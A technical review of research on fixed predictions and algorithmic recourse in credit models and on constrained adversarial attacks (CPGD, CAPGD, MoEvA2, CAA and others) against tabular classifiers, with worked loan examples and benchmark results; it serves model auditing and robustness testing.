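Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three credit datasets, after converting continuous columns such as income into bands. The table gives the share of refused applicants whose prediction was fixed.

| Dataset | People | Columns | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5,842 | 43 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
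| German Credit | 1,000 | 36 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 23 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, the boosted trees and the random forest have nearly the same AUC (0.788 and 0.785), which is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. A lender could therefore choose the boosted trees and leave fewer people with fixed predictions without losing accuracy. The choice is harder on the other two datasets, where the more accurate model has more fixed predictions. On German Credit, the random forest has the higher AUC (0.794 against 0.761) but four times the share of fixed predictions. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest has almost no fixed predictions but the lower AUC (0.793 against 0.844).

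A small example from the same paper shows why training for accuracy can produce fixed predictions. Two columns record whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or over, and both can only go from 0 to 1. Of the 42 people with a 1 in both columns, 27 fail to repay, while most people in every other group repay. The most accurate model refuses those 42 people, and none of them can leave the group.

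*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) instead builds recourse into the training of boosted trees. The lender requests a rate, such as recourse for 70% of rejected applicants, and the method guaranteed that rate on new applicants in 11 of 12 simulated deployments. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that relate columns, such as "open accounts are at most total accounts", because the method works out the possible changes one column at a time.

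### What partial constraints get wrong

Kothari and colleagues used their complete sets to check two existing methods, AR and DiCE, that suggest to refused applicants what to change. AR uses a solver and works only for linear models, while DiCE works for any model. Both can enforce some constraints on single columns but not relations between columns.

For logistic regression on HELOC, 77.8% of refused applicants have recourse. When AR enforced only immutability, whole numbers and basic limits, it suggested a change to 99.9% of them. Since it missed nobody who had recourse, about 22% got a false "yes". Many others had recourse but got the wrong advice, and in total 95.5% of refused applicants received an impossible suggestion. Adding the rules about which columns can only rise or fall reduced the false "yes" answers to about 8% and the impossible suggestions to 41.1%. (The paper's main text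 gives about 99% even with these rules, but its detailed table gives 85.9%.)

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, AR suggested a change for 84.4% of refused applicants, exactly the share who have recourse. Its yes/no answers about who has recourse were therefore right, but 40.7% of refused applicants received a suggestion they could not follow. A correct count of people with recourse does not show that the advice is usable.

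DiCE also missed recourse that existed. For the boosted trees on HELOC, it suggested an impossible change to 42.1% of refused applicants and found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom had recourse. Only 15.2% received a change they could make, although 77.7% had one. Discarding the impossible suggestions would leave 84.8% of refused applicants without a suggestion, and the lender could not tell which of them have no way to get approved.

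Explanations can mislead applicants in the same way. US lenders have to give reasons for a refusal, and *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) finds that standard explanation methods often name columns that the applicant cannot change or would not benefit from changing. For one person refused credit, the reachable rows showed that only monthly income and having several credit lines could change the decision.

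### Checking whole regions

Listing the rows that people in a dataset can reach doesn't cover future applicants. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore check every possible person in a region, such as all women of a certain age. They call a region responsive if everyone in it has recourse and confined if nobody does, though many regions are neither.

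The ReVer method searches a region for the largest confined box, or proves that the region contains none. It needs the model and the constraints but no data. In the toy model above, "under 25" is a confined region because a guarantor and savings add at most 2 points each, and approval requires 5.

ReVer searches for proofs of this form. For a linear model and a given box, the claim that someone in the box has recourse can be written as a list of linear inequalities. If the inequalities have no solution, then by Farkas' lemma some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. The solver chooses the box and the weights together.

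Farkas' lemma applies only to continuous variables. But Lawless and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, allowing fractions doesn't change the answer for one-hot rules, whole-number limits and simple orderings of two columns. This result depends on the model being linear, as in the earlier example with three weighted categories.

Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with checking only the people in the training data. On HELOC, this simpler check labeled 37.4% of 155 regions responsive although each contained a possible person with a fixed prediction. Such people appeared in the test data in only 1.9% of regions, so most of the missed cases are rare or hypothetical applicants. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, the simpler check labeled 4 of 20 regions confined although someone in each could change the outcome. ReVer took under five seconds per region on average.

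They also audited a public score that Pennsylvania uses in criminal sentencing. Even when they let everything except age and gender change, including the whole criminal record, they found two groups that can never score as low-risk. They give men aged 21 to 25 as an example, and later work by some of the same researchers mentions men under 21.

ReVer works only for linear models, and its output can be long. On each of the three benchmark datasets, it found at least 100 confined boxes.

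### Sampling when the list is too long

Nobody can list every reachable row if income can take any value. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) instead sample reachable rows at random and estimate the share that the model approves. Sampling also allows for uncertain side effects, such as savings that may or may not grow when income changes.

If the model refuses all 29 rows in a random sample of reachable rows, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it would approve fewer than 10% of all reachable rows. To show that the share is below 1%, the tester needs 299 refusals and no approvals. Neither result proves that recourse is impossible, because a person needs only one successful change and can choose it deliberately. If the model approves one reachable row in 10,000, a random sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including an approved row.

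Cheon and colleagues applied the test to a model that predicts who will be arrested again, trained on data from 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. They allowed prior arrests and the related counts to fall to zero. Of the people the model predicted would be arrested again, 17.3% had predictions that counted as fixed at the 1% threshold. They then relaxed one constraint at a time, and freeing the age at release or the drug-abuse column made the most difference. The model relied on those columns more than on the criminal record.

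Loose constraints have a less predictable effect on the share of changes that succeed than on a yes/no answer. When Cheon and colleagues selected a bot detector using a simplified, larger reachable set, it appeared that no account could evade the detector. Under the exact constraints, 57.1% of its predictions were open to manipulation. The larger set keeps every successful change but can add many unsuccessful ones, which probably pushed the share below the 5% threshold.

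### Who decides what is possible

Kothari and colleagues recommend indisputable constraints that apply to everyone, such as physical limits and the encoding of the columns. Real people have fewer options than these constraints allow. So if the audit finds no reachable row with a favorable prediction, the applicant has none, but if it finds one, the applicant may still be unable to reach it. Kothari and colleagues therefore use the audit to flag harmful models and not to certify safe ones.

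This reasoning fails if the constraints are too strict. For German Credit, Kothari and colleagues also freeze the loan amount, its duration, the type of job and the type of housing. A "no" then means the applicant cannot get this particular loan, though the model might approve a smaller one. Their printed rules for Give Me Some Credit seem to contain a mistake, because one lets the real-estate loan columns only rise and another lets them only fall. Enforcing both would freeze the columns and could produce false "no" answers.

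Limits on single columns matter too. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) studies models that predict from examples supplied with each query. It proves that if no column has a limit, one changeable column is enough to give everyone recourse, though the change might be to a salary that nobody earns.

When experts disagree about constraints, Kothari and colleagues suggest keeping only those that all the experts accept. If a prediction is fixed under these shared constraints, it is also fixed under each expert's full set.

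Applicants can also state their own limits. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes first asking people which columns they can change and then computing advice. An applicant who cares for a relative, for example, may be unable to earn more, even if others can. In the paper's experiments, enforcing these personal limits left some people without any recourse. It also revealed differences between demographic groups in how difficult the recommended changes were, differences that were hidden when everyone had the same constraints.

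## Adversarial search that respects the constraints

When there are too many rows to list and a solver would run out of time, a tester can still run an adversarial search, which changes a real record a little at a time until the model's decision flips. However, most small changes make the record invalid. For their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, on 4,000 loan applications. PGD flipped a neural network's decision for 22.2% of them, but none of the changed records was valid.

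PGD uses the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each column's value would increase the model's error. It moves every column by a fixed amount in that direction, shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget $\epsilon$, and repeats. For example, the loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If the model refuses this loan but scores low instalments favourably, PGD lowers the instalment regardless of how it changes the amount, so the first step already breaks the instalment formula.

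At first, researchers adapted image attacks to tables one domain at a time. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists several such attacks, including FENCE, which changes a column and then updates the columns that depend on it. FENCE's code was closely tied to botnet data. The 2021 framework instead takes the rules as input, so the same attack can run on any table.

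### The mutability mask

A mutability mask has one entry per column, 1 if the search may change the column and 0 if it may not. A gradient-based search multiplies the gradient by the mask so that its steps don't change the frozen columns. An evolutionary search mutates only the columns marked 1. Simonetto and colleagues froze 19 of the 47 columns in the loan data because the lender controls them, and 324 of the 756 columns in the botnet data.

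A computed column such as the instalment should have a mask entry of 0, but the search must still be able to recompute it when the amount changes. The final immutability check has to skip this column, because otherwise every loan with a new amount would count as a violation.

The tester also has to decide what information the search can use. In the 2023 version of their attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues define ten scenarios from five levels of access to the model and its training data, each with and without knowledge of the constraints. A lender testing its own model has full access to the model, the training data and the constraints, so it can run the strongest search.

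### Turning rules into penalties

Rules in the 2021 framework combine comparisons and lists of permitted values using "and" and "or". Below, $\omega$ is a rule, $f$ is a column and $\psi$ is a numerical expression, such as a single column or the instalment formula.

Simonetto and colleagues convert each rule into a penalty, a number that is 0 when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The cap of 25,000 dollars in the last example is invented.

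| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\psi_1 \le \psi_2$ | $\max(0, \psi_1-\psi_2)$ | 22 open accounts out of 20: 2 |
| $\psi_1 < \psi_2$ | $\max(0, \psi_1-\psi_2+\tau)$, with tiny $\tau$ | Two equal values: $\tau$ |
| $\psi_1 = \psi_2$ | $\lvert\psi_1-\psi_2\rvert$ | Instalment of 300 where the formula gives 332.14: 32.14 |
| $\psi \in \{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_k\}$ | Distance to the nearest permitted value | Term of 45 months where 36 and 60 are permitted: 9 |
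| $\omega_1 \wedge \omega_2$ | Sum of the two penalties | 22 of 20 accounts and an instalment of 300: 34.14 |
| $\omega_1 \vee \omega_2$ | Smaller of the two penalties | "Term is 60 or amount is at most 25,000" for 25,010 dollars over 36 months: 10 |

The sum in the fifth row adds accounts to dollars, so a tester has to put the penalties on comparable scales. Otherwise the search may leave a rule about accounts broken because the dollar amounts are much larger.

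The framework's gradient attack, CPGD (constrained PGD), subtracts the penalties from the quantity that PGD tries to increase:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\ \ell(h(x+\delta), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures the model's error. Suppose the search moves the instalment of the example loan in steps of one dollar while the amount stays fixed. The first step lowers it to 331.14, and the penalty now pulls it back up. If that pull is weaker than the gain in the model's error, the instalment keeps falling and the search ends far outside the valid domain. If the pull is stronger, the next step returns to 332.14, where the penalty vanishes and the instalment falls again. The search then alternates between a valid row and one that is a dollar off, so the result depends on when it stops. Smaller steps help, but rounding to the cent leaves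 room for an error of only half a cent. To get anywhere, the search has to move the amount and the instalment together.

Penalties also make it hard for a gradual search to change a categorical feature. If the term must be either 36 or 60 months, a search moving from 36 to 60 has to pass 48, where the penalty is 12, so it rarely leaves the original category. CPGD leaves such non-convex rules out of the gradient and instead repairs the row after each step.

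On the loan network, CPGD flipped the decision for 22.03% of the applications, but did so with a valid row for only 9.85%. Doubling the iterations to 2,000 raised the second figure to just 10.75%. On the botnet network, CPGD found nothing. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relation constraints, whose gradients can pull the row in conflicting directions.

### Repairing the row after each step

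Projection, or repair, moves a candidate back into the valid domain before the search continues. Suppose a step leaves the example loan with an amount of 10,400 dollars, an instalment of 325, 8.6 open accounts, and values of 0.7 and 0.3 in the columns for 36 and 60 months. The repair rounds the open accounts to 9 and checks that this is at most 20. It sets the larger of the two term columns to 1 and the other to 0. It has to compute the instalment last, because the instalment depends on the term as well as the amount and rate. The result is 345.43 dollars. If the step had left 0.4 and 0.6 in the term columns, the term would have become 60 months and the instalment 231.34 dollars.

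CAPGD (Simonetto et al., 2024) combines penalties with a simpler repair. After each step, it sets column $f$ to the value of $\psi$ for every rule of the form $f = \psi$. CAPGD also adapts its step size, which starts at twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since then. Each move mixes the new step with a quarter of the previous move. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random row nearby, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid rows.

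The 2024 paper measures robust accuracy, the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. An invalid result counts as a failed attack. Switching off the repair during the search raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4% for one network and from 2.6% to 17.9% for another. The repair made almost no difference on the phishing and hospital data, probably because few of their rules are exact formulas that it can recompute.

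The first of repair's two weaknesses is that it can undo the attack. Suppose the model approves the example loan only because a step lowered the instalment to 300 dollars. Repair restores the instalment to 332.14 dollars, and the model refuses the loan again. For the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues ran ordinary PGD to the end and then used the solver Gurobi to look for a valid row nearby. On the botnet data, the solver found one for every original row, but the model classified all of them correctly. On the loan data, it found a valid row within the budget for only 2.43% of the applications, and the model classified those correctly too.

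The other weakness is that the repaired row may exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the model's inputs divide amounts by 39,000 dollars and instalments by 1,300. Raising the amount by 15,600 dollars is a change of 0.40, within the budget. But the repair raises the instalment by about 518 dollars, another 0.40, and the combined straight-line distance is about 0.56. CAPGD shrinks the change before it repairs the row, so its output can exceed the budget, and a tester has to measure the distance again after the repair.

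### Evolutionary search

MoEvA2, the other attack in the 2021 framework, searches without gradients. It keeps a population of candidate rows and rates each one on three numbers, where lower is better: the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original row, and the sum of the penalties.

The first generation consists of copies of the original record, which already satisfies every rule. To make new rows, MoEvA2 picks random pairs of parents and combines a stretch of columns from one with the remaining columns of the other. It then randomly changes some of the unfrozen columns within their ranges.

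Combining two valid loans can produce an invalid one. If one parent has an amount of 9,800 dollars and an instalment of 325.50, and the other has 10,000 and 332.14, a child may inherit 9,800 and 332.14. Its penalty is 6.64. MoEvA2 doesn't repair this row or reject it immediately, but compares it with the others. Suppose the model refuses a loan when its score is at least 0.5:

| Candidate | Refusal score | Distance | Penalty |
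|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 6.64 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

Candidate D is worse than A on score and distance and no better on any other objective, so MoEvA2 drops D first. A, B and C survive because each beats the others on at least one objective. B is already a valid adversarial example. C is invalid, but its low refusal score may be useful to a later generation.

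This search found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of the loan applications and all of the botnet rows, where CPGD had mostly failed. It needs only the model's scores, so it also works on random forests, although less well. On those, it found valid examples for 41.5% of the loan applications, 39.3% of the malware rows, 31.9% of the phishing rows and 5.4% of the botnet rows.

MoEvA2's drawback is that it is slow. With the settings of the 2024 paper, it creates 100 new rows in each of 100 generations, so the model has to score about 10,000 rows for every original. CAPGD takes 10 steps from each of its two starting points. Exact formulas also slow the search, because a random change to the amount and the instalment almost never satisfies the formula to the cent. The search finds valid rows most easily when it leaves the loan terms alone and changes other columns.

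### CAA

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD failed. After each attack, it checks whether each resulting row satisfies the constraints, stays within the perturbation budget, and causes the model to misclassify it.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five kinds of neural network and four datasets covering phishing links, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic, and the survival of intensive care patients (WiDS). They used a budget of 0.5 and attacked only rows from the class that matters most in each dataset, such as rejected loans. The table shows robust accuracy (%) and run times (seconds) for two of the networks, RLN and TabNet.

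| Data and network | Before attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Time, MoEvA2 | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 74 | 19 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 165 | 58 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 98 | 112 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |
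| WiDS, RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 52 | 49 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |

CAPGD alone took between 1 and 9 seconds in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. It had no effect on the botnet data, so CAA takes slightly longer than MoEvA2 there. On the loan data, CPGD left the accuracy of all five networks unchanged, while CAPGD reduced the RLN network's accuracy to 0.2%.

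The two parts of CAA, CAPGD and MoEvA2, find different examples. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on 477 original rows where the search methods failed. MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 where the others failed, and the older search BF* on only 5. BF* was also much slower, taking 10,472 seconds on the last combination in the table, compared with 25 for CAA. CAA gave the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in every combination but one, where BF*'s was 0.6 percentage points lower.

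### Generative models with a repair layer

All of these attacks run a new search for every row. In *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to produce adversarial examples directly. Most of their generators are GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network produces rows while another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes an original row and is trained to output a realistic, slightly changed version that flips the target model's decision.

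To keep the output valid, Dyrmishi and colleagues add a repair layer that enforces linear inequalities. The layer processes the columns in a set order and changes a value only if a rule requires it. Suppose the generator returns 22 open accounts but a total of only 20. If the total comes first, the layer lowers open accounts to 20, and if open accounts come first, it raises the total to 22. Only the first order is acceptable if the total is immutable. The layer also has to make sure that later columns can still take valid values. If the total can be at most 50 and the generator proposes 60 open accounts, the layer has to cut these to 50 before it sets the total.

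The researchers tried using the layer only when the trained model generates rows, and using it during training as well (C-AdvDGM). The WGAN generator gave the best results. The table shows its success rates in per cent on the HELOC credit data, counting only valid rows.

| Target network | Error before attack | No layer | Layer added after training | Layer in training | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
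| RLN | 28 | 31 | 93 | 46 | 99 |
| VIME | 26 | 34 | 77 | 75 | 99 |
| TabTransformer | 28 | 33 | 73 | 95 | 100 |

Across all generators, datasets and networks, adding the layer after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, and including it in training did so in 37. Training with the layer took up to 4.7 times longer, but generating the rows took at most 0.12 seconds more. The trained WGAN produces its rows in less than a fifth of a second, so it could be useful when a tester needs very many of them.

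The method is less reliable than MoEvA2, though. On the WiDS data, no version clearly raised the networks' error rate above its level on unchanged rows. The layer handles linear inequalities and some if-then rules, so it would cover the instalment formula only if the interest rate and term were fixed.

A ranking of attacks from one paper may not hold in another. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that CPGD succeeded on 94% of the phishing rows for an RLN network, compared with 83% for CAPGD. In the 2024 CAA paper, however, CPGD lowered an RLN network's accuracy on phishing data only from 94.4% to 92.8%. The two papers used separately trained networks and may have used different settings.

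### Attacks published since CAA

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, address the problem that a fixed penalty may be too weak. Their attack, CAPx, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and it treats the flip itself as one more constraint. For each rule $j$, the objective contains

$$\lambda_j \zeta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j \zeta_j^2$$

where $\zeta_j$ is the size of the violation. After every step, the algorithm adds $\rho_j\zeta_j$ to $\lambda_j$. At intervals it also increases $\rho_j$ for every rule that the row still breaks, up to a cap. If the instalment stays one dollar off and $\rho_j$ is 1, the pull towards the formula therefore grows from 1 to 2 to 3 over successive steps, until it outweighs the pull in the other direction.

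With 300 iterations and a small population for MoEvA2, CAPx succeeded on 45.2% of the loan applications and MoEvA2 on 19.4%. With 625 iterations and a population ten times larger, MoEvA2 reached 69.4% and CAPx 56.6%, but each of MoEvA2's iterations took about six times as long. On four other datasets, from computer networks, medical devices and water plants, the two methods' success rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points at the larger setting. Nishad and colleagues did not compare CAPx with CAPGD or CAA, so it is unclear whether CAPx improves on them.

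Another search, for a single change that works on every row, succeeded for 75.4% of the medical device rows but only 2.9% of the loans. Relation constraints probably explain much of the difference. Adding 400 dollars to a 36-month loan at 1% a month requires raising the instalment by 13.29 dollars, but the required increase varies with the rate and term.

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data back into realistic data. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a refinement. Each refinement step moves the row towards realistic data, then makes a small move in the direction that most reduces the violation. Dogoulis and colleagues measure the violation as the sum of squared errors over six relation constraints on the loan data:

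| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CARDIFF broke the rules far less than the other attacks and fooled the model more often than PGD and CPGD, though less often than CAPGD. But even a small violation makes a row invalid. If CARDIFF's average violation of 1.84 came entirely from the instalment rule, measured in dollars, the instalment would be 1.36 dollars off. A tester needs to know the share of rows that satisfy every rule, which the average violation doesn't give. The robust accuracy figures probably count invalid rows too, since plain PGD had found no valid adversarial loans in the 2021 tests. CAPGD's high violation is odd, because its repair recomputes columns that have an exact formula.

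CARDIFF needs rules with a gradient, so it can't directly enforce whole numbers or one-hot groups. It also works poorly when a row starts too far from valid data. Each correction moves the row in a direction that reduces the violation, so the row can get stuck where it is still invalid but every small change makes the violation worse.

The TCGE algorithm aims for exact validity. *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) describes it as an addition to existing attacks that applies the largest change the constraints allow. For example, if open accounts cannot exceed total accounts and an attack proposes 25 when the total is 20, the largest valid value is 20. Equations are harder to satisfy than inequalities like this one. Changing the amount alone breaks the instalment formula, so the instalment has to change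 too. Alhussien and colleagues say that TCGE covers linear and non-linear relations, guarantees valid adversarial examples and adds little run time. The guarantee can only cover rules that the tester has supplied. In four domains, TCGE was more effective and efficient than a specialised constrained attack.

### What a failed search proves

A valid adversarial example found by any method shows that the model is not robust on that row, but a failed search doesn't show that it is robust, because a longer search may succeed. In the 2021 tests on the botnet network, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of the rows after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. The RLN botnet network has a robust accuracy of 94.0% in the table of CAA results, but this fell to 24.1% with 200 generations and 0.0% with 1,000. Another botnet network, STG, stayed at 95.3% after 1,000 generations. It may be robust,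 or a longer or different search may find more adversarial examples.

The loan results are direct evidence that CAA misses examples. The STG loan network's measured robust accuracy under CAA was 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. True robust accuracy cannot be higher at 5, because that budget permits every change that a budget of 1 permits. With the larger budget, CAA therefore missed valid examples that it had found with the smaller one, for about 10% of the applications.

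A solver that returns UNSAT for an exact encoding proves that no valid example exists within the budget. If it times out, it proves no more than a failed search does. The two methods work well together because the search gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and the solver gives a lower bound. Suppose a search flips the decision on 40 of 100 applications, and a solver proves that 35 of the other 60 cannot be flipped. The model's robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, and the tester knows which 25 applications need more computing time.

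## Experiments that compare unconstrained, filtered and constrained attacks

Building constraints into an attack takes work, so many testers run an unconstrained attack and discard every row that violates a constraint. This post-hoc filtering often leaves very few rows. Some researchers conclude that the constraints protect the model, and others that the attack was bad at producing valid rows.

### How many results are invalid

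Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, attacked models on two datasets. NSL-KDD contains network connections, labelled as normal or as one of four kinds of attack, and the other contains 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages. The researchers kept 11 columns for the connections and 10 for the web pages, and used a program that learned 5,330 rules from the first dataset and 1,995 from the second. On both datasets, at least 60% of PGD's results broke a rule once it had taken more than ten steps, and the highest share was 82%.

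Next, they used a solver to repair the invalid rows, allowing it to change up to a fifth of the columns. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy, and they concluded that constraints make models more robust. Some repairs did undo the attack, and the model classified those rows correctly. But the solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing rows that PGD had altered, and the researchers counted every unrepaired row as correctly classified. Much of the recovered accuracy could therefore come from failed repairs.

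Results from their own attack, CSP, suggest that PGD caused many of those failures. PGD changes every column at each step, while CSP changes only the most influential one. After ten steps, at most 10% of CSP's results broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's. The solver could make nearly all of CSP's results valid.

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust" (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*). Their attack checks each change against the network protocol before making it. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on network data, about as often as on images. Even when it could change only five randomly chosen columns, it succeeded about half the time.

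The two papers used different rules, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 2020 rules mostly specify which values can occur with which protocol, while the 2021 rules can link all the columns at once. In the 2021 experiments, enforcing the rules at every step sometimes kept the search within a small region around the original row. Tight rules can therefore protect some rows, but showing this requires a search that looks for valid rows.

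In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and filtered out the invalid results. Up to 80.3% of the results were invalid, and for most attacks, filtering reduced the measured damage by 52.49% to 99.84%. Four attacks, including PGD, produced no valid adversarial examples against a convolutional neural network (CNN). Grini and colleagues interpret this as evidence that complex models are more robust. However, three of those four attacks change every column, so they easily violate domain constraints, and the experiment doesn't show whether a valid adversarial example exists for the CNN.

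The filter may also have discarded too much. Grini and colleagues write that they round the 0/1 columns to the nearest whole number, but their printed algorithm casts the values to integers, which in common programming languages turns 0.95 into 0. If their code does this, a connection whose TCP column has dropped to 0.95 is left with no protocol and counts as invalid, whereas rounding would have kept it valid.

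### What a filtered count measures

Suppose a model rejects every loan above 10,000 dollars. An applicant asks for 10,100 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month, so the instalment is 335.46 dollars. An unconstrained attack lowers the amount to 9,900 dollars, and the model approves the loan. But the attack leaves the instalment unchanged, and the instalment formula gives 328.82 dollars for the new amount, so a filter that checks the formula discards the row.

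The same would happen for any other applicant, so the filtered count would be zero. A model that gave everyone the same answer would also have a count of zero. But the first model is easy to fool, because the applicant only has to ask for 200 dollars less and let the lender recompute the instalment.

An unconstrained attack ignores the rules for valid loans, so almost all its results are invalid whether or not the model is robust. The filtered count therefore measures how often the attack produces a valid row by chance. It can still be used to estimate how well a check on incoming rows would stop an attacker who doesn't know the rules.

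Constrained attacks also need a final validity check. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that TabularBench discards examples that break its constraints, but it also has attacks that use the constraints during the search. The problem arises when the tester applies the constraints only in the final check.

### The same attack under four conditions

Zeng and colleagues use FraudBench to test how much the result depends on where the constraints are applied. They run CAPGD without constraints, filter the results of that run, rerun CAPGD with projection after each step, and then add a mutability mask to the projection. The model is a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack takes ten steps and, before any repair, can change each column by at most 0.1 in the model's units. The results are averages over three random seeds.

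The four datasets cover Lending Club loans, online transactions (IEEE-CIS), simulated card transactions (Sparkov) and real card transactions (CCFD). Each run uses a tenth of the data and keeps a fifth of that for testing, so the test sets contain about 26,800 loans, 11,800 online transactions, 25,900 simulated transactions and 5,700 real card transactions.

The table gives the PR-AUC, which measures how well the model ranks frauds or defaults above other cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data. A valid flip is a changed prediction on a row that passes all the rules.

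| Data (PR-AUC before attack) | Attack | PR-AUC | Valid rows | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (0.308) | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| | Filtered | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| | Projection | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| | Projection and mask | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| | Filtered | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| | Projection | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
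| | Projection and mask | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (0.626) | Unconstrained | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| | Filtered | 0.626 | 100% | 0 |
| | Projection | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| | Projection and mask | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |
| CCFD (0.683) | Unconstrained | 0.598 | 100% | 0 |
| | Filtered | 0.598 | 100% | 0 |

On Lending Club, an average of 3.7 valid flips per run amounts to 11 loans across the three runs. Projection finds more than 2,000 valid flips per run against the same model, which a tester who saw only the lower number would probably call safe.

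The filtered PR-AUC is even more misleading than the count. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it equals the score before the attack. Zeng and colleagues say they compute it only on the valid results, but the share of valid results on these datasets rounds to zero, leaving almost nothing to score. The numbers make more sense if the program restores the original row whenever it discards a result, because the filtered PR-AUC would then measure the model's performance without an attack.

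### Why the mask has opposite effects

On Lending Club, adding the mask raises the number of valid flips from 2,071 to 2,832, although it gives the attack fewer columns to change. The mask makes existing flips valid without adding new ones. With projection alone, 73.2% of the flips are valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. The total is almost the same with the mask, but all of the flips are valid.

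This is probably because the projection on this dataset repairs the instalment but not rules such as "open accounts are at most total accounts". Without a mask, the attack can break those rules by changing credit-bureau columns. The mask freezes these columns at their original values, but the attack can still flip the prediction through columns that the borrower influences, such as the loan amount and income.

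On IEEE-CIS, the number of flips falls from about 198 with projection to 4 with the mask, and the PR-AUC rises almost to its pre-attack level. Most of the model's weakness there is in columns that Zeng and colleagues assume a fraudster cannot control, such as internal risk features. They call this mask conservative. If a fraudster can influence some of the frozen columns, the true number of flips is higher than 4.

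The count of 93.7 for projection alone is probably also too low. The projection on IEEE-CIS repairs one-hot groups but not negative values, so a row becomes invalid if the attack lowers a count feature that was already zero. More than half of the projected rows are invalid, and resetting negative values to zero might make some of the discarded flips valid.

On Sparkov, projection alone raises the PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440, which suggests that most of the unconstrained attack's damage came from impossible category values. Only about 156 of the 25,900 transactions are frauds, so if all 17 remaining flips were frauds, about one fraud in nine would get past the model. But the benchmark counts changed predictions in either direction, so some of the 17 may be legitimate transactions that the model now flags.

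An unconstrained attack doesn't show whether a real applicant could use the weakness it finds or whether that weakness exists only on impossible rows. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri and colleagues (2026) call such results on network data "model-space vulnerability" and don't claim that an attacker could generate the traffic.

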